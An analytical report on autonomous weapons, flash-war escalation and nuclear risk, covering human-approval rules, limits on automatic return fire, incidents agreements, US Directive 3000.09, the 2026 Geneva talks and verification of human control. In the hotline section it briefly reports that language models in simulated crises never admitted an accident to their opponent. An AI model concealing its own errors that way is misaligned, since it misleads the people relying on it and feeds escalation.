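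Participants in the 2024 survey estimated how much each of six policies would reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe, and their answers hint at how much of that risk they attributed to AI. The median expert thought that an assessment of the risks from AI would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster thought 7 percent. If experts thought an assessment could remove a fifth of the risk, they must have attributed at least about that much to AI. But participants probably overrated single policies. The experts' six separate estimates compound to a reduction of about 65 percent, although they expected only 50 percent from all six together. Participants also answered before the Pentagon's AI-first strategy and the large-scale use of AI targeting in Iran.

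AI probably adds little to nuclear risk at present, because rival forces with automatic permission to return fire are not known to have faced each other. That could change quickly if such forces are deployed. Experts put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at about 2.4 percent per decade. If better warning software cut that risk by a tenth, it would fall by 0.24 percentage points. If one in five cases of nuclear use kills more than 10 million people, AI would add back only 0.06 points under the table's middle values, so it would make the world safer overall. Under the high values, it would add almost 10 points, about 40 times the reduction from better software.

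## Human control, limits on automatic response and agreements between rivals

No two forces that return fire automatically are known to have faced each other, so governments still have time to decide what such forces will be allowed to do. The table lists five measures that could stop competition from leading to catastrophe.

| Measure | Link it weakens | Who bears the cost | Does it help a state that acts alone? | Could a rival check it? |
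|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Delegation | Crews who wait while under fire | Yes against accidents, no against a surprise attack | No |
| Weaker or fewer automatic answers | Fast interaction | Units that absorb the last salvo | Yes | Not in advance |
| Limits on area, time and shots | Damage from errors | Commanders, who lose reach | Yes | Only if the limit is physical |
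| Minimum distances | Fast interaction | The side that wants to be close | Rarely | Yes, by radar |
| Hotlines and an incidents agreement | Escalation after a clash | Both sides, a little | No | Yes |

None of these measures stops states from competing, and several leave each side free to automate a great deal.

### Approval by a person

In the earlier example of two groups of armed boats 2 km apart, software on both sides answered every attack within seconds, and the force grew 237-fold in five minutes. If officers in just one navy take two minutes to approve each answer, a round trip lasts 137 seconds instead of 20. Only two round trips then fit into five minutes, and the force roughly doubles.

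This works only if the officers use the two minutes. If they approve every answer after five seconds, there is time for 13 round trips, and the force still grows to about 114 times its starting size. To make a real decision, an officer needs information that the software lacks, the authority to refuse, and superiors who don't punish refusals.

Armed forces could test whether officers properly check targets before approving them. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, using X-ray software that sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag to see whether the screener notices. A targeting system could likewise mix false targets into an exercise. If officers approve 18 out of 20 of them, their approval is not a real check on the system.

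Crews bear most of the risk of waiting for human approval. In a real attack, an enemy that fires every ten seconds can launch 12 salvos while an officer spends two minutes deciding. A navy can avoid much of this danger by leaving its interceptors on automatic and requiring approval only for shots at the enemy's boats and launchers, because shooting down incoming weapons doesn't escalate the fighting.

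Approval also takes staff, so a rival that skips the checks can run more drones with the same number of operators.

### Limits on automatic answers

A navy that returns fire automatically can still make its responses weaker than the attacks. If its software responds with 80 percent of the force of each attack, the exchange dies out as long as the rival responds with less than 125 percent of the force of each attack it receives. But the navy doesn't know how strongly its rival will respond, and its own responses may be stronger than it intended.

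Limiting the number of automatic answers is more reliable. Suppose a rival's boat fires by mistake, and the navy's software may answer once before it has to wait for a person. The rival's software replies, then stops because the navy's boats have not fired again. With a gain of 1.2 on both sides, the three salvos total 3.6 times the first shot. Without the limit, the total over five minutes would be about 1,400 times the first shot, if the ammunition lasted. With a limit of three automatic answers, it would be about 13 times.

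The drawback is that the navy's boats take the last salvo without firing back. An enemy that knew the limit could also provoke the one automatic response, then launch its main attack while the boats waited for orders. The navy therefore has good reason to keep the limit secret, but then it does nothing to reassure the rival.

A limit on automatic response stops an accidental spiral even if the other side doesn't know about it, because the exchange ends when one side stops firing. This makes it one of the best measures for a state to adopt alone. The experts in the South China Sea wargame gave similar advice about safety rules for uncrewed craft.

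The limit works much like the five-second pause that an exchange imposed during the 2010 crash, except that each navy has to build it into its own weapons.

### Limits on area, time and ammunition

Targeting errors can kill many people even if nobody shoots back. Suppose 100 drones carry several bombs each, every drone passes over 200 harmless vehicles an hour, and the software mistakes one vehicle in 1,000 for a target. In five hours the drones would make about 100 mistakes. Limiting them to one hour would cut this to 20, and also limiting them to places with a tenth of the traffic would cut it to two.

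For more than a century, international law has allowed some simple autonomous weapons to operate unsupervised but limited how long they can do harm. A 1907 Hague convention bans drifting sea mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. A 1996 protocol requires most anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days.

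A time limit would also make a ceasefire easier to keep when jamming prevents an army from recalling its drones. If the drones shut down after 30 minutes, the last attack comes at most 30 minutes after the last launch.

The limits make the drones somewhat less useful to commanders, since the enemy may be able to hide until the drones shut down, but they also protect friendly troops and save ammunition.

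A rival can check a limit more easily if it is physical. A drone with a small battery can't search for five hours, and a boat with four launch tubes can't fire 40 missiles before someone reloads it. A software limit gives a rival much less assurance, because the owner can change "one hour" to "ten hours" with an update. Wreckage can sometimes reveal what was in the software, as it did with the Russian Molniya drone, but designers can prevent this by encrypting the memory.

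### Distances, hotlines and an incidents agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and some collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required their ships to keep far enough apart to avoid collisions, use agreed signals, and refrain from mock attacks such as aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. The two navies also met every year to discuss what had gone wrong. Dangerous incidents became less frequent, although relations between the two countries were also improving.

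The agreement needed no inspectors because each captain could see what the other ship was doing.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model. States would use it to share information about how they deploy military systems that rely on machine learning. He thinks it could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea.

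Sharing information would do little during the first five minutes of an automated clash, so the agreement would be more useful if it also had rules about behaviour. A minimum distance between forces would be a good rule to include. If two groups of boats stay 30 km apart instead of 2 km, there is time for only one exchange of missiles in five minutes. Each side can check the other's position with radar and aircraft. The agreement would also have to ban firing back at the mere launch of a missile, because software that reacts to launches can start a spiral from any distance, but a rival could not check compliance with this ban.

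The distance rule would most restrict whichever side wants to get close. China uses ships to push its neighbours out of waters it claims, and uncrewed boats would be a cheap way to do this more. The United States sends reconnaissance craft close to the Chinese coast. Each would give up something it values, and neither would gain much by keeping its distance if the other did not.

A hotline is mainly useful in the hours after a clash, while governments decide how to respond. In Payne's simulated crises, no language model admitted an accident to its opponent. An admission would not be enough on its own, because an attacker could falsely claim that a deliberate attack was an accident.

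Suppose a government thinks an attack is equally likely to have been accidental or deliberate. Suppose also that a state responsible for an accident would always admit it, and that half of deliberate attackers would claim an accident too. Hearing the claim should raise the government's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to 67 percent. If the other side also withdraws its boats at once, and only one deliberate attacker in 20 would do both, the estimate should rise to 95 percent. An agreement could list such steps so that officials wouldn't have to invent them during a crisis.

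This requires both sides to answer the phone. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### American rules for autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. They can exercise that judgement when they launch a weapon, so the directive does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon at the time, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

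The 2023 directive does set some useful limits. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. A weapon must also stop or request instructions if it can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. This second rule is a version of the limits on area and duration described above, but each commander sets the numbers.

These rules may be changing. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum's aim, which is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline was 3 September, and it isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon has finished the update.

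A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the danger that a rapid update would pose to American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that danger if it shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement. He had reason to ask, because the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

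An update could also improve the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and that the Pentagon should use the revision to tighten its definitions. Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel has approved some on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but they are not law until both houses and the president agree.

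The Pentagon is building a single headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, for its scattered drone programmes. The command should reach its first working stage by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

A yearly review could keep the directive up to date with the technology, but it makes the directive less reassuring to a rival, because Chinese planners can't count on the rules staying the same from one year to the next.

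### Declarations and promises about nuclear weapons

Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. They promise, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration isn't binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. It may make accidents less common among its supporters, but the most dangerous clashes would be with countries that haven't endorsed it.

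The November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is more valuable in this respect because it comes from two rivals, but it is narrow. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves each country free to automate its warning systems, its intelligence analysis and its president's briefings.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision about nuclear weapons. The word "informing" is important because a false alarm can mislead people before they make any decision. But if passing on a warning counts as being in the loop, the promise permits an officer to pass on one that only software has assessed.

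Britain and France have also said that humans should control nuclear use, but Russia has not. A government that never wanted to automate a launch gives up little by making such a statement, and a rival can't check it. These statements may be most useful inside the government that makes them, where an official can cite them against a colleague who proposes a system like Dead Hand.

Votes in the UN General Assembly show broad support for international action on autonomous weapons, though the Assembly can't require any state to give up a weapon. In December 2023, 152 states voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, four voted against, and 11 abstained. A year later the vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States supported both resolutions but voted against another in 2025.

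### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Any of its 128 member states can block a decision. In September 2026 an expert group finished a report on what an agreement might contain. Supporters of a treaty thought the text was weak but good enough to start negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

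The member states met in Geneva that November to decide. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that, by the campaigners' count, 98 states supported or were open to a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened over the week. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Under the draft at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been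 removed by half past three.

Under the final text, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide later whether the instrument will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. He told AFP that the group should work out which weapons the law forbids and which it only regulates (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

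Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result a defeat, and that description seems fair. The expert group can write a good text, but the two states that weakened the mandate can also block the text in 2028.

States also disagree about the most basic terms. They have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to the Australian Army website The Cove. At the expert group's meeting in March 2026, the American delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care". Good faith is a state of mind, and a commander can have it without being able to control the weapon, for example when a swarm can't be recalled.

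### The case for a ban

A ban on lethal autonomous weapons would stop militaries from letting machines select and attack targets by themselves. Two forces then couldn't fight at machine speed, and neither side would need to guess how strongly the other would respond to a given action. Fujimoto and Benz cite a recommendation by Simmons-Edler and colleagues to ban any use of autonomous weapons that is independent of humans.

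A clear prohibition is also harder to interpret loosely than a standard such as "appropriate" judgement. It could discourage companies from building the banned weapons and make them harder for smaller armies to buy, which matters because drones like the Molniya are cheap and easy to build.

Supporters can write a treaty without Russia's consent. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008 by negotiating outside the CCW, without the United States, Russia or China. Løvold thinks serious states should now do the same for autonomous weapons.

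Such a treaty could spare many civilians, but it would do less to prevent a war between great powers, which would not be bound by it. States may also leave when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

A ban would also need an exception for automatic missile defence, which dozens of countries already use and are unlikely to give up. This exception could bring back the main danger, because a navy whose uncrewed boats return fire would say that they are only defending themselves. To prevent a flash war, the treaty would have to distinguish shooting down a missile from shooting at the boat that launched it.

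### The case for narrower rules

Narrower rules would start from that distinction. States could allow automatic interceptors but require a person's approval for any shot at a launcher, a crewed vessel or anything that might belong to a nuclear command system. They could also agree on distances and time limits. States would give up less military advantage than under a ban, so those with the most advanced weapons might be more willing to agree.

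The Geneva talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which was designed to protect civilians and spare soldiers unnecessary suffering, not to prevent escalation. Its debates therefore concentrate on whether a machine can tell soldiers from civilians. Two groups of uncrewed boats far out at sea could obey humanitarian law perfectly while their exchange of fire grows out of control, because warships are lawful targets. Rules about return fire would fit more naturally in negotiations between the United States and China, or between NATO and Russia.

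Opponents of narrow rules reasonably argue that a state allowed to build autonomous boats for defence will own all the hardware it needs for attack, and could drop the restrictions within minutes in a war. Rules that permit the weapons may also make them seem normal and remove the pressure for a ban.

Whether a ban or narrow rules would work better depends on which harm a treaty is supposed to prevent. A ban seems better for cheap drones that hunt people, because it would apply to every army and these drones have little defensive use that would justify an exception. Narrow rules look more promising against a flash war, because the few powerful states that could fight one refuse a ban. Governments could pursue both a ban on these drones and narrow rules against a flash war.

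### Can anyone verify human control?

Both proposals face the objection that a rival could cheat. Nuclear arms control relied on things that inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

Inspectors have nothing comparable to measure in an autonomous weapon. A drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't can have the same body, camera and computer. An inspector who was allowed to read the code would not know if it was changed the next day, and no military would willingly show its targeting software to an enemy, who would use it to design better decoys. Fujimoto and Benz add that methods for finding out what goes on inside an AI model are not yet good enough to convince all experts.

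In the repeated two-state game, slower detection makes cheating more tempting. If a rival needs ten years to notice, a state does better by complying only if it values each year at least 90 percent as much as the year before. A leader who worries mainly about the next election or the next war may not value the future that much. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections.

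Arms-control researchers have suggested a partial remedy. Each force would keep a sealed electronic record of every attack and who approved it. The force could regularly publish a short code computed from the record. The code reveals nothing by itself, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the record later. After an incident, the force could disclose the relevant entries to show that a sailor, not a machine, had fired. This would make it harder to change the record afterward, but it couldn't show that the sailor had looked at the evidence or that the force had recorded every attack.

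The objection is therefore strong against rules about who or what makes a decision, but much weaker against rules about behaviour that others can see. Radar can measure the distance between boats, and satellites can count many of the launchers on a ship or in a port. The objection is also weak against measures that help a state even if its rival cheats. A navy that limits its own automatic responses prevents accidental escalation without having to trust anyone, though it still needs protection against a deliberate attack.

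Good verification can't keep an agreement in force if governments no longer want it. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads and included inspections, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on military AI, because states are still working out what they want to do with the technology. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of fixed limits. An incidents agreement is one such measure, and the United States and China could start with one covering the uncrewed craft they already send into the same waters.
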